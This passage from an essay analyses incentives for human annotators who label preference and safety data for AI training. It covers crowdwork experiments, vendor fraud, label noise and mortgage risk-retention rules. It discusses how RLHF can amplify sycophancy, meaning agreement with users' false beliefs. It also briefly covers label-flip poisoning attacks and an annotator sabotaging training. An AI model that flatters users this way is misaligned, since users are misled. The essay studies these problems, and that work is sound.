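The evidence on limited liability is weaker. In some high-stakes sessions, the researchers gave officers 200 rupees at the start, the most they could lose through bad decisions. These officers bought more information and approved slightly fewer loans, but neither difference was statistically significant. The abstract nonetheless lists limited liability among the factors that muted the effect of incentives. The experiment doesn't establish this, though it may well be true, since 200 rupees was less than two hours' wages and nobody's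 job was at risk.

The most troubling result concerns the officers' opinions of the loans. They rated each applicant's credit risk on 15 criteria, knowing that the ratings wouldn't affect their pay and that the staff running the experiment would never review them. Even so, officers on volume pay rated the same loans as safer, by up to 0.16 standard deviations in the main results. That is enough to move an average loan to about the 56th percentile. (The paper's introduction gives a larger figure, 0.3.)

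Cole and colleagues offer several explanations. Officers who look less hard find fewer warning signs. They may also worry about looking foolish if they approve a loan they rated badly, or they may convince themselves that the loans they want to approve are good. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Whatever the cause, a bank that paid officers for volume would end up with worse loans and ratings that made them look better.

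Developers often ask annotators to rate their confidence in a label or explain it in writing. If annotators respond to pay as these officers did, one who earns more by finishing quickly could sincerely report high confidence in a label she barely considered. A developer that used those ratings to choose which labels to recheck would then skip the ones that most needed rechecking.

*Do Loan Officer Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Sumit Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David, 2012) studies a similar test at a real American bank, which moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. According to Cole and colleagues' summary, the officers paid by volume took more risks and their loans did worse. This supports the argument against paying annotators per comparison. It's less relevant to annotators on an hourly wage, who resemble the officers who stayed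 on salary.

### Higher pay, bonuses and a sense of purpose

Most experiments on paid online judgment have used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks for little pay. Mason and Watts published two such experiments in 2009, each with several hundred workers. In one, workers put traffic photographs in order, and in the other they solved word puzzles. Workers who earned more per task did more tasks but didn't do them any better. They also thought the work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than workers who earned less.

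In Mason and Watts's experiment, the payment method made more difference than the amount. Workers who had to complete a whole puzzle to get paid did better work for less money than workers who earned a little for each word. A vendor that doubles its rate per comparison may therefore get twice as many comparisons that annotators only skimmed. But the experiment only tested whether money motivates people who have already taken the work, and a vendor that pays more may also attract better annotators.

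Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen tried many more schemes in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011). They asked about 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers questions about the content of a website, and divided them among more than a dozen financial and social incentives. Most had little effect on accuracy. The ones that helped combined money with a reason to think about what other workers would answer. In one, the researchers threatened to cut workers' pay for disagreeing with the others. In another, they asked workers to predict other people's answers and told them that this would affect their reward.

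Those schemes suit questions that have a right answer, because careful workers will tend to agree on it. On questions of taste, like the one about the necklaces, the schemes would hide real disagreement.

Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, concluded that bonuses for good work improve it only on tasks where more effort produces better results. Bonuses helped with proofreading, where anyone who rereads the text is likely to find another mistake, but not with transcribing handwriting, presumably because a worker who can't make out a word won't read it any better for more money. Where bonuses did help, how good the work had to be to earn one made little difference, as long as the bonus was big enough to notice.

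In one study, Mechanical Turk workers on a flat rate behaved as if their pay depended on quality, because they thought the buyer might reject bad work. Annotators on flat pay have the same worry. Experiments that compare a bonus with flat pay may therefore underestimate how much incentives matter, since the flat-pay group already has an incentive to do good work.

A sense of purpose can partly substitute for money. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner hired about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers to label medical images. They told one group that it was marking tumor cells to help medical researchers, gave a second group no explanation, and told a third that its labels would be thrown away. Workers in the first group were more likely to take the job than those in the second and labeled more images, but their labels weren't significantly better. The third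 group labeled about as many images as the second, but the quality of its labels was lower.

Annotators who don't know whose model they are training are in much the same position as Chandler and Kapelner's second group. On this evidence, telling them what the labels are for might get the developer more labels, but not much better ones. It would be worse if annotators believed that nobody used their work, which could easily happen when a vendor keeps pausing and canceling a project.

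### Effort, skill and an answer key

In these experiments, having a stake in the result improved people's judgment when more effort made them more accurate and somebody could score the result. Proofreading met both conditions, and the loan files met them to a degree, because the researchers knew how the loans had turned out.

Simple arithmetic explains why both are necessary. Suppose an annotator chooses between two answers and earns a bonus, b, if her label matches an answer key. She is right with probability q₁ if she is careful and q₀ if she skims, and the key itself is right with probability r. If her mistakes and the key's are unrelated, being careful raises her expected bonus by

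b × (q₁ − q₀) × (2r − 1)

Suppose that on the ibuprofen question a careful annotator is right 90% of the time, a skimmer 50%, and a pharmacist's key 95%. If an annotator earns a bonus b for matching the key, being careful raises her expected bonus by 0.36b. If she values the extra time at $1, a bonus of $2.80 is enough to persuade her to be careful. If the vendor checks only one label in ten, the bonus for a match has to be about $28.

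If careful reading raises a generalist's accuracy on a corporate tax question only from 50% to 55%, the bonus would have to be more than $22 even if the vendor checked every label. Hiring an accountant would be cheaper. This task is skill-limited, meaning that the annotator's accuracy is limited by her knowledge, while the ibuprofen question is effort-limited for anyone who can use a drug reference. For the necklaces, no key can show which answer she really prefers. If a key is no better than a coin flip, r is ½ and the whole expression is zero, so no bonus is large enough.

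In some feedback work, effort clearly improves accuracy and the developer can check the results. An annotator who checks an answer's claims against a source document will find more errors if she reads more closely, and the developer can plant errors to see whether she catches them. The same is true of deciding whether a reply breaks a specific written rule. Qualified people also compare medical or legal answers more accurately when they put in more effort, but the developer has to pay another expert to score their judgments.

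The quality of a rubric is harder to judge. A lawyer who thinks for an hour will probably write a better checklist than one who takes ten minutes, but the developer may not know which it got until it has trained a model on it, and perhaps not even then. When an annotator writes a request meant to defeat the model, the developer can run the model to see if it fails, but the model also appears to fail if the annotator's reference answer is wrong. A bonus for stumping the model therefore rewards some careless writing as well as clever writing, unless someone also checks the answers. And where the safety rules are unclear, as with the chatbot that suggested tea for a cough, annotators have no agreed answer to match, however hard they try.

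Giving annotators a stake in the result works best on tasks that somebody can score, but on those tasks the developer can already check the labels and reject bad ones. A bonus tied to a score works least well where labels are hardest to check. The remaining option is to tie the annotator's reward to what the trained model does instead of to an answer key.

### Training a system that decides for you

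Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, came close to testing whether people judge more carefully when they share in the result. In their online experiment, 161 students in Frankfurt each made 30 choices between two ways to split money with a partner. The selfish option always gave the chooser at least as much as the other option, and usually more. An algorithm then learned from those choices and made one more choice on the student's behalf, for real money.

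Some students knew only that, while others learned that the algorithm would also use their choices to decide for a pair of strangers in a later session. This didn't change their behavior. They chose the selfish option 71% of the time, compared with 70% for the first group. A third group also stood to receive half of whatever the chooser in that later pair earned. They chose the selfish option 73% of the time, which wasn't significantly different, but they decided faster than the group with no share in the outcome, taking 9.9 seconds rather than 11.9.

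A fourth group had the same stake, except that each member had a 50% chance of receiving half of the future partner's earnings instead of half of the future chooser's, so a selfish algorithm might hurt them. They chose the selfish option only 59% of the time and took 13.9 seconds, 41% longer than the students with the simple share. Their choices changed more than self-interest alone would explain.

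Sharing in the result made people quicker, while the risk of losing out made them slow down. The simple share presumably rewarded what most of them already wanted to do, so they had little to think about. If the comparison carries over to feedback, giving an annotator stock in the developer would resemble the simple share, and making her rely on the model's medical advice would resemble the risk of losing out.

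I think the timing results are weak evidence about how carefully people chose. Each group had only 30 to 34 choosers, and the researchers hadn't planned the timing analysis in advance. Dividing money also has no right answer, so people who took longer may just have found the choice more uncomfortable.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022), the same researchers varied how much each person's choices influenced the algorithm. People chose more selfishly when it learned from many people at once, so that no single person had much influence. An annotator who supplies a thousand of a million labels has far less influence than anyone in that experiment.

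American experiments offer more hopeful evidence about how people behave when they have nothing to gain. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In their second experiment, with 339 people, some participants learned that their responses would train an AI they would face later, while others learned that the AI they trained would face only other people. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than a control group that heard nothing about training, and the two training groups did not differ significantly.

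These American participants gave up money to improve a system they would never encounter, whereas Klockmann and colleagues' students didn't change their choices to benefit strangers. The Americans saw a reminder on every round that the AI was learning from them, which may have kept them thinking about the consequences. Generosity also cost them little, since the bonus could never exceed 15 cents.

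The effect also appeared in later work. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five studies in which people changed their behavior to teach an AI. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the changed behavior persisted afterwards, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024).

But people can change an answer without thinking harder about it. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) ran three more experiments and concluded that people training an AI relied more on intuition than on deliberation. Participants turned down unfair offers even though accepting them would have earned more, both at the time and later. If annotators react the same way, reminding them that a model will learn from their labels could lead them to mark the answer they think an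 AI ought to give, without making them more likely to look up the drugs.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these people were labeling chatbot answers. Recent experiments with annotators who do similar work have mostly varied things other than the annotators' stake in the result. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed annotators' training and the wording of the question, and paid flat amounts meant to work out to $15 an hour. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to compare answers for safety, and promised a bonus to anyone who correctly answered a set of questions with known answers. But the experiment compared two kinds of test question and offered everyone the bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

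Researchers who study how people make decisions with AI don't treat pay very systematically either. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 88 of their papers and found that participants received base pay plus a bonus in 47, and a flat amount in most of the others. The researchers usually didn't explain how they chose the amounts.

No published experiment seems to have compared flat pay for preference or safety annotators with pay that depends on how well the resulting model turns out. A developer could run such an experiment by randomly dividing 300 annotators into teams, giving every team the same comparisons, and training a separate reward model on each team's labels. Some teams would earn a flat rate and others a bonus that depended on how often their reward model agreed with a panel of experts. Varying team size would also test the free-rider argument. If the large teams with a bonus were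 no more careful than the teams on flat pay, giving a whole workforce a share in the model would waste money.

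## What is known about commercial labels and the harm bad ones do

Nobody has published that experiment, so most of what outsiders know about the quality of commercial labels comes from leaked documents and from workers who talked to reporters. These sources are good evidence that some annotators cheat and that at least one large vendor struggled to stop them, but poor evidence of how common cheating is, because reporters look for striking cases.

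### Contractors who used AI, guessed or picked the worst answer

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reports that OpenAI contractors lost their work for using AI. It draws on internal documents and interviews with three people who did this work. One said that in a group of thousands, "there are tons that have been caught." Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This person said they had needed a boost and had felt no joy in the job and no sense of contributing to society.

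Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor. The company replied that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

The contractor with the termination letter is a fairly clear case of low effort that the threat of removal didn't deter. But "tons" could mean 2% of the workforce or 20%, and nobody can count the people the threat did deter. Detection is also uncertain. One of the documents tells reviewers not to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, so they have to rely on their own impressions.

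Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had helped train models for several companies. This person either paid no attention and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer, hoping to sabotage the training. Choosing at random is a commitment level of zero, as in the coin-flip model. Sabotage takes more effort, because the annotator has to read both answers to know which is worse. Annotators who want the model to fail need a different remedy from those who want to finish early, and a small bonus for a better model probably wouldn't change the saboteurs' minds.

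The fourth contractor doubted that any of this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too, and for one person that's about right. Suppose 100 annotators label the ibuprofen question, and careful ones choose B 90% of the time. One guesser, who chooses B half the time, lowers B's share from 90% to 89.6%, and one saboteur, who chooses B only 10% of the time, lowers it to 89.2%. If 20 people guess, the share falls to 82%, and if 20 sabotage, to 74%.

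### Spam in a project for experts

A better-documented failure took place at Scale AI between March 2023 and April 2024, in "Bulba Experts," a program that helped train Google's models. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes internal documents about the program that Inc. magazine obtained. Scale was supposed to staff it with experts in the relevant fields, but contributors flooded it with work described in the documents as spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

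Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid because too few people were available to catch them, and that some came back after Scale had removed them. A former queue manager, whose job was to approve other people's work, recalled that Scale's staffing team had once "dumped 800 spammers" on their team. The same manager said customers asked for people with certain degrees, but nobody verified the degrees. Some of Scale's countermeasures were crude, such as excluding contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela.

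Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies. It said the documents showed it had safeguards to find and remove spam before anything reached customers.

This case combines three problems. People who submitted gibberish for money committed fraud. People without the required degrees may have worked hard but lacked the skill. And if the former manager is right about the degrees, the vendor neglected its screening, as a lender does when it doesn't call an applicant's employer. This last problem is the closest match to the mortgage story, and it concerns the vendor's effort rather than the annotators'.

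The case also counts somewhat against the view that repeat business keeps vendors careful, because Scale risked losing one of the industry's most valuable customers. Google stayed at the time and was still Scale's largest customer in 2025, when Meta bought its stake in Scale. Perhaps Scale did remove the spam before delivery, or perhaps Google couldn't see it or considered the rest of the work worth the price. The published evidence doesn't show which.

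A second leak partly shows how Scale classified its workers. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Business Insider found spreadsheets, open to anyone with the link, that marked some contractors as "low quality" and others as "cheating". Scale therefore did try to separate poor work from dishonest work. Other files named people it had "mistakenly banned", so a count of banned annotators would include some honest ones. It would also miss everyone who cheated without being caught. Scale said it was investigating and had blocked public sharing of its documents.

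### Accounts for sale

Some annotators aren't the people the vendor thinks it hired. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on Outlier, which Scale owns, and on similar platforms. Because vendors pay more in rich countries, an account registered in Canada or Spain is valuable to someone in Kenya or India. Some people buy an account. Others work on someone else's and split the pay with the owner.

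Two reporters used false names to test the market for accounts. One met a dealer who wanted to register an Outlier account with a Spanish resident's identity, and who said he prepared ten false accounts a day for work. The reporter broke off contact before the registration went through. He also paid another dealer $70 for an account, then $30 more. The dealer demanded a further $50 and never handed anything over, so some dealers cheat buyers. The other reporter advertised for people to work on an account for 40% of its earnings, and spoke to six people who took up the offer, all from Kenya. One complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

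Outlier didn't answer the reporters' questions directly. It said that every contributor must pass an identity check before starting, and that it promptly investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany had noticed it banning many more people.

This is fraud, but it needn't produce bad labels. One of the Kenyans, who was advertising himself, said he had experience in math and chemistry and that other people lost their accounts for submitting poor work. Still, someone who gives up half of an account's earnings has a reason to do the job well if he wants to keep the other half. The more certain harm is that the developer no longer knows whose judgment it has bought. If it wanted opinions from Canadians or pharmacists, it may not have got them.

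Replacement accounts also weaken the threat of removal. In the earlier example, removal cost an annotator $6,000 because she expected ten more weeks of work worth $600 a week to her. If she could buy a working account for $100 and start again within a week, she would lose about $700. A five-point risk of removal would then cost her $1.75 instead of $15 for each hour she works.

### How many online workers use AI

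Researchers have measured AI use among online survey participants, the nearest available substitute for annotators. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 Americans about $15 an hour to answer questions about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected participants of AI use if the participants admitted it or their copying and pasting suggested it. On the same five-minute survey, they suspected 8% of participants from Prolific and 83.7% of those from Mechanical Turk.

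Everyone in the study had an approval rating above 98% on their platform, so a good record did not guarantee reliable answers. The Mechanical Turk figure calls for some caution because it comes from only 49 participants, about 41% of whom had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm that any particular answer came from an AI model.

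The Prolific figure has independent support. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyzed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025 and found that about 9% submitted answers consistent with AI help or with getting someone else to write them. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) report a higher number, 34%, in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, but it measures whether people had ever used AI this way. According to Stanford GSB, they asked around 800 Prolific users about their past survey work, and about two-thirds said they had never used AI to answer open-ended questions. Someone who did it once last year would count toward the 34% but probably not toward the 9%.

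Programs that fill in surveys without any human involvement are a separate issue. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (April 2026) covered research in which Prolific concluded that such programs weren't yet a problem in practice. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that they could be, objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the answer and hadn't let outsiders examine its detection tool.

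AI use is sometimes associated with better answers and sometimes with worse ones. In the keystroke study, people who seemed to have used AI outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of such people answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people let a chatbot write the long answers and then, without reading them, clicked through the multiple-choice questions, which is the format preference labels use.

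The researchers also blocked copy and paste for another group on Mechanical Turk. Suspected AI use fell but stayed above 27%, and 29% of the participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that required an explanation. When these participants lost one shortcut, they found another, as we would expect from the moral hazard argument.

The 8% and 84% rates of AI use may not hold for vendors' own annotators. Professionals paid $50 an hour have more to lose than survey takers paid $1.25 for five minutes, and they work under closer supervision, but their work is more tedious and lasts much longer. Their AI use can also be hard to detect, because an annotator who asks a chatbot whether A or B is better and then clicks on B leaves no pasted text.

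### No baseline for comparison

No published data follow a vendor's label quality over several years, so nobody can say whether it has declined. The surveys don't establish a trend either. Xu and Malkin cite an earlier estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used AI, well below their own figure. But the workers in the earlier study were summarizing texts, and the researchers detected AI use by another method. The difference could come from the task, the method or the people.

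There is no good comparison between outsourced annotators and a developer's own staff either. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) comes closest. It had 50 people on Prolific judge pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference dataset. Their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, while the researchers who built the dataset had agreed with its annotators about 63% of the time. That seven-point gap is small for a comparison between two separate studies. The researchers also understood the task better, and outside annotators had produced the labels that both groups were compared against.

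Published error rates include errors that carelessness didn't cause. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites reports of more than 20% noise in many preference datasets, where noise means labels that differ from some reference, such as an expert's choice. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects such figures, including one set of questions on which 19% to 37% of human labels and 15% to 34% of labels from AI models were noisy. Moral hazard can't explain the AI models' errors, and whatever causes those may also cause many of the human ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise found noise throughout the public datasets it examined, whatever the source of the labels, and argues that noise tends to concentrate on complex or ambiguous prompts.

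### Why random errors cancel and shared errors don't

How much harm bad labels do depends on whether annotators make the same mistakes. Reversing a fraction ε of careful labels at random has the same effect as the coin flips described earlier, with 1 − 2ε in place of the commitment level η. If careful annotators would choose B 90% of the time, B still gets 66% of the labels when 30% are reversed. It keeps its majority until ε reaches 50%, when the labels contain no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes a training method that uses the same factor to correct for the average effect of the reversals if the developer knows ε, though it cannot recover the individual labels.

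Random errors therefore mostly raise the cost of labeling. If a fraction ε of labels are randomly reversed, a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to be equally sure which of two closely matched answers people prefer. That is about 1.6 times as many if 10% are reversed and about six times as many if 30% are.

Shared errors affect majority votes differently. When the shorter answer is better, the probability that a majority vote picks it depends on what annotators do when they are careless. The table gives this probability for the earlier annotators who are careful on only half their comparisons.

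| Labels per comparison | Annotators flip coins when careless | Annotators choose the longer answer when careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% |
| 5 | 84% | 41% |
| 25 | 98% | 31% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 16% |

Developers seldom buy 101 labels for one comparison, but training a reward model on many comparisons of the same kind has a similar effect, because the model learns whatever pattern the labels share. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2008 study in which the combined judgments of non-experts matched the quality of experts' labels, a result that helped make crowdsourcing popular. Combining judgments in this way depends on people making different mistakes.

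Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider stress as a shared influence on annotators. They suggest that annotators who spend weeks on distressing material might come to favor answers that offer immediate comfort. If 20% of labels come from annotators in that state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall share of labels favoring that answer rises by 3 points (0.2 × 0.15), say from 50% to 53%. Buying more labels does not reduce this shift.

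They also calculate how much information is lost when annotators in the same group resemble one another. If n annotators share a workplace, and the correlation between their judgments is ρ, then N annotators are worth only

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 is worth about 48. Correlation alone doesn't push the average in any particular direction, but it makes the average much less reliable than the number of labels suggests. These figures are illustrations. Nobody has measured the correlation among preference annotators, and the effect of stress on their choices is a hypothesis.

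Annotators who use AI could also make the same mistakes as one another instead of independent ones. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers resembled one another more than human answers did. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, and six of those named Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants named a scientist. If a few hundred annotators consult the same two or three chatbots, the developer pays for human preferences but gets those chatbots' preferences repeated a few hundred times.

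Shared errors can also come from sources other than annotators. Wu mentions a bug in the scoring of UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only by looking through the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

### How training magnifies a small tilt

A 3-point shift sounds harmless. But developers use the reward model to push the main model toward high-scoring answers, and this can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the process for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In the standard formulation, the trained model gives an answer y the probability

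π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(βr(y))

where π₀ is the model before this training, r is the reward model's score and β measures how hard the training pushes.

Suppose that 53% of the time, annotators choose an answer that agrees with the user over an otherwise equally good one that doesn't. The reward model then scores the agreeing answer about 0.12 higher. Suppose also that the original model agrees with a user's false belief in 10% of its answers. If the scores differ in no other way, training with β = 10 raises this to 27%, and β = 20 raises it to 55%.

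Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases sycophancy exactly when agreement goes with higher values of e^(βr) among the original model's answers. Under light training, this roughly means that agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Training magnifies a bias in the scores but doesn't create it, so they trace the bias to the annotators' preferences. If the original model is already certain not to agree, there is almost nothing to magnify. In their experiments, these score gaps were common and changed the models' behavior in every configuration they tried.

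Random errors have no such effect. If annotators are indifferent between agreeing and correcting, reversing some of their labels at random leaves the split at 50%, apart from chance variation. If they prefer correction, random reversals make its advantage smaller but don't turn it into a disadvantage.

### What experiments with noisy labels found

Researchers usually study bad labels by corrupting good ones and training a model on the result. In 2024, Gao and colleagues did this with a model of 770 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, that summarized Reddit posts and answered questions. They treated a larger model's preferences as correct. When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points reduced the trained model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could reduce it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved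 the model when 45% of the labels were wrong.

That was encouraging for developers who bought cheap labels, but Gao and colleagues tested only errors that didn't consistently favor one kind of answer: random reversals, errors that were more likely when the choice was close, and errors from adding random noise to the scores. All three did about the same damage. The researchers didn't test a workforce that always prefers the longer answer.

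Moderate random error also did limited harm to reward models in more recent experiments. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels was right 84.3% of the time on a standard test. Accuracy fell to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random and to 75.7% when half were. A shared error that shifted all the ratings along the scale in the same way had little effect. Accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, presumably because the shift mostly preserved which answers ranked higher. A shared error does serious damage when it favors one kind of answer over another.

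Wu reversed labels in Anthropic's dataset and found that accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, can hide the damage. With 10% of the labels reversed, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of good and bad answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller of two models and about 33% for the larger. Wu then used corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. As the number of answers increased, the corrupted models' scores for the chosen answers rose, even when half of the training labels were wrong and a clean reward model's scores showed no improvement.

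Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the clearest winners left most of the reward model's signal intact, while reversing the 30% that were closest nearly destroyed it. Annotators who save effort by guessing on hard questions could therefore do particular harm. The danger is smaller than the experiment suggests, though, because Wu reversed all the close comparisons, and an annotator who guesses gets about half of them right.

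Even when a computer can check a model's answers, training needs good human labels, because someone has to write the answer key. Several researchers had reported that models could learn mathematics almost as well from wrong keys as from right ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked one of the datasets behind these reports and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. After they removed these, a model trained only on wrong answers scored 9% lower on a standard math test than one trained on clean data. When only 10% of the answers were wrong, the loss was about 1.5%.

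They then studied real human mistakes in a dataset of questions paired with database queries. When they checked 600 pairs by hand, 372 (62%) needed correcting. They trained five models on both the original and the corrected pairs, and accuracy was 5% to 12% lower with the originals. This is some of the best evidence that errors in human-made data harm a model in practice, but it doesn't show that the people who wrote the queries were careless. Zhu and Kang attribute such errors largely to ambiguous questions and complicated databases, which fits the view that bad labels come from the task.

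### Training around the errors

A developer that can't get better labels can try to make its training less sensitive to bad ones. Some methods treat every label as slightly less certain. Others discard labels that are implausible according to a reward model. Still others, such as the one in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), estimate how likely each comparison's label is to be reversed.

The newest of these methods handle random errors well. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reversed between 10% and 30% of the labels in a dataset and compared each resulting model with one trained by the ordinary method on the original labels. When both models were trained by the ordinary method, an automated judge preferred the one with reversed labels 45.9% of the time at 10% reversed and 34.5% at 30%, where 50% would mean no harm. With a method that gives less weight to unreliable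 labels, the figures were 53.4% and 55.1%, possibly above 50% because the original labels also contained errors.

The errors that method had to find were random reversals, so it may not catch other mistakes that careless annotators make. Zhu and Kang tried five improved training algorithms on math problems with half the answers wrong. None clearly beat the basic algorithm trained on the same data, and all did at least 3% worse than the basic algorithm trained on clean data. The wrong answers came from a language model, so they were plausible mistakes rather than random ones.

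Errors that many annotators share are even harder to correct by giving surprising labels less weight. If most labels favor the longer answer, this method will discount the labels of careful annotators who chose the shorter one. Filtering with a reward model has a similar weakness because it introduces the reward model's own mistakes, as *PORT* (2026) points out. A small number of deliberately reversed labels can also do a lot of damage, so *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes discarding or down-weighting the labels with the most influence on training.

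### A rare error in safety labels

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 safety labels, 1,000 for each of 100 kinds of conversation, and annotators get a random 10% of them wrong. The dataset then has 10,000 bad labels, but about 900 of the 1,000 labels for each kind of conversation are right, so the model can still learn the correct rule for every kind.

In another version, the annotators make mistakes on only one kind of conversation, in which the chatbot warmly tells users that a parent is mentally ill. The dataset has 1,000 of these answers, and the annotators approve 800 because they sound kind. Only 0.8% of all the labels are wrong, yet the model learns to diagnose users' parents. If one conversation in a thousand is of this kind and the chatbot has ten million conversations a day, 10,000 users a day encounter the fault.

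By the usual measure, the second dataset is much better, with 99.2% of its labels correct instead of 90%. If the developer rechecked 100 of those labels at random, it would find no errors about 45% of the time. To find the errors, it would have to check each kind of conversation separately, which requires some idea of where to look. People who want something harmful from a chatbot make matters worse, because they keep trying until they find the kind of request it handles badly, then make that kind of request far more often than ordinary users would.

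Reward models seem to withstand random errors in safety labels fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that the reward model's scores on safety questions stayed between 74% and 90% under every kind of noise except completely random labels, and attributes this to the right answer usually being clearer in safety questions. That is reassuring about annotators who occasionally click the wrong button, but a benchmark of mostly clear cases is a weak test of the harm done by mistakes that annotators share.

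Random errors do cause trouble when a developer uses labels to measure a rare harm. Suppose a new model gives 100 harmful answers in 10,000, and annotators get 10% of the labels wrong at random. They flag 90 of the harmful answers and 990 harmless ones. If the next version gives twice as many harmful answers, the number of flags rises only from 1,080 to 1,160. A developer that knew the error rate could subtract the expected false alarms, or pay to have every flagged answer checked again.

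Neither remedy works if annotators share the mistake. Those who approved the warm diagnoses during training would approve them again when the developer tested the model before release, as would anyone else who judged by tone. The developer would find fewer problems than before, because training had taught the model to give answers these annotators like.

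## Making producers keep part of the risk

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made the mortgage industry keep some of its credit risk, the risk that borrowers won't repay. The duty falls on the sponsor, the firm that pools the loans and sells securities backed by them, rather than on the lender that approved each borrower. Under *Credit Risk Retention* (2014), a rule written by six federal agencies and published in the Federal Register, a sponsor must keep at least 5% of the credit risk and may not hedge it or pass it to someone else.

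*Ballard Spahr discusses Risk Retention Rules* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2014) explains that the sponsor can choose which 5% to keep. It can hold a vertical interest, which is 5% of every class of security in the deal, from the safest to the riskiest, or a horizontal interest, which is a slice worth 5% of the deal that absorbs the first losses. It can also combine the two.

The choice strongly affects incentives. Suppose a pool of loans worth $100 million loses $3 million. A sponsor with a vertical interest loses $150,000, while a sponsor with a horizontal interest loses the whole $3 million. If the pool loses $8 million, the vertical sponsor loses $400,000 and the horizontal sponsor loses $5 million. The vertical sponsor always saves 5 cents by preventing a dollar of losses, much like a member of a large team. The horizontal sponsor saves the full dollar, but only until its $5 million stake is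 gone, after which further losses cost it nothing.

The rule also has large exemptions. A sponsor doesn't have to keep any of the risk if the pool consists entirely of "qualified residential mortgages". Mondaq's *Final US Credit Risk Retention Rules Adopted* notes that the definition doesn't limit the size of the loan relative to the home's value or set a standard for the borrower's credit history. Most of the restrictions on hedging and selling the retained stake eventually expire, according to Morgan Lewis' *A Guide to the Credit Risk Retention Rules* (2024).

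European law has a 5% requirement too, but it also restricts buyers. Bankers quoted in GlobalCapital's *CLO supply to improve, but risk retention ruling could dent European demand* expected regulated European investors to stop buying American deals in which nobody had to keep a stake. Developers could do the same without a law by refusing to buy from vendors that won't accept some of the risk.

### What retention did to loans

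Lenders had stakes of different sizes before the law, so economists could compare them. *How Important is Having Skin in the Game?* (Demiroglu and James, 2012) is the source of the finding about affiliated lenders that Frame described. James (2010), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities*, gives figures from an earlier version of this work, which covered loans slightly safer than subprime. By August 2009, pools in which one company made all the loans, packaged them and collected the payments had lost 2.1% of their value, compared with 4.4% for pools whose sponsor had made none of the loans. These figures adjust for recorded differences between the borrowers and the loans.

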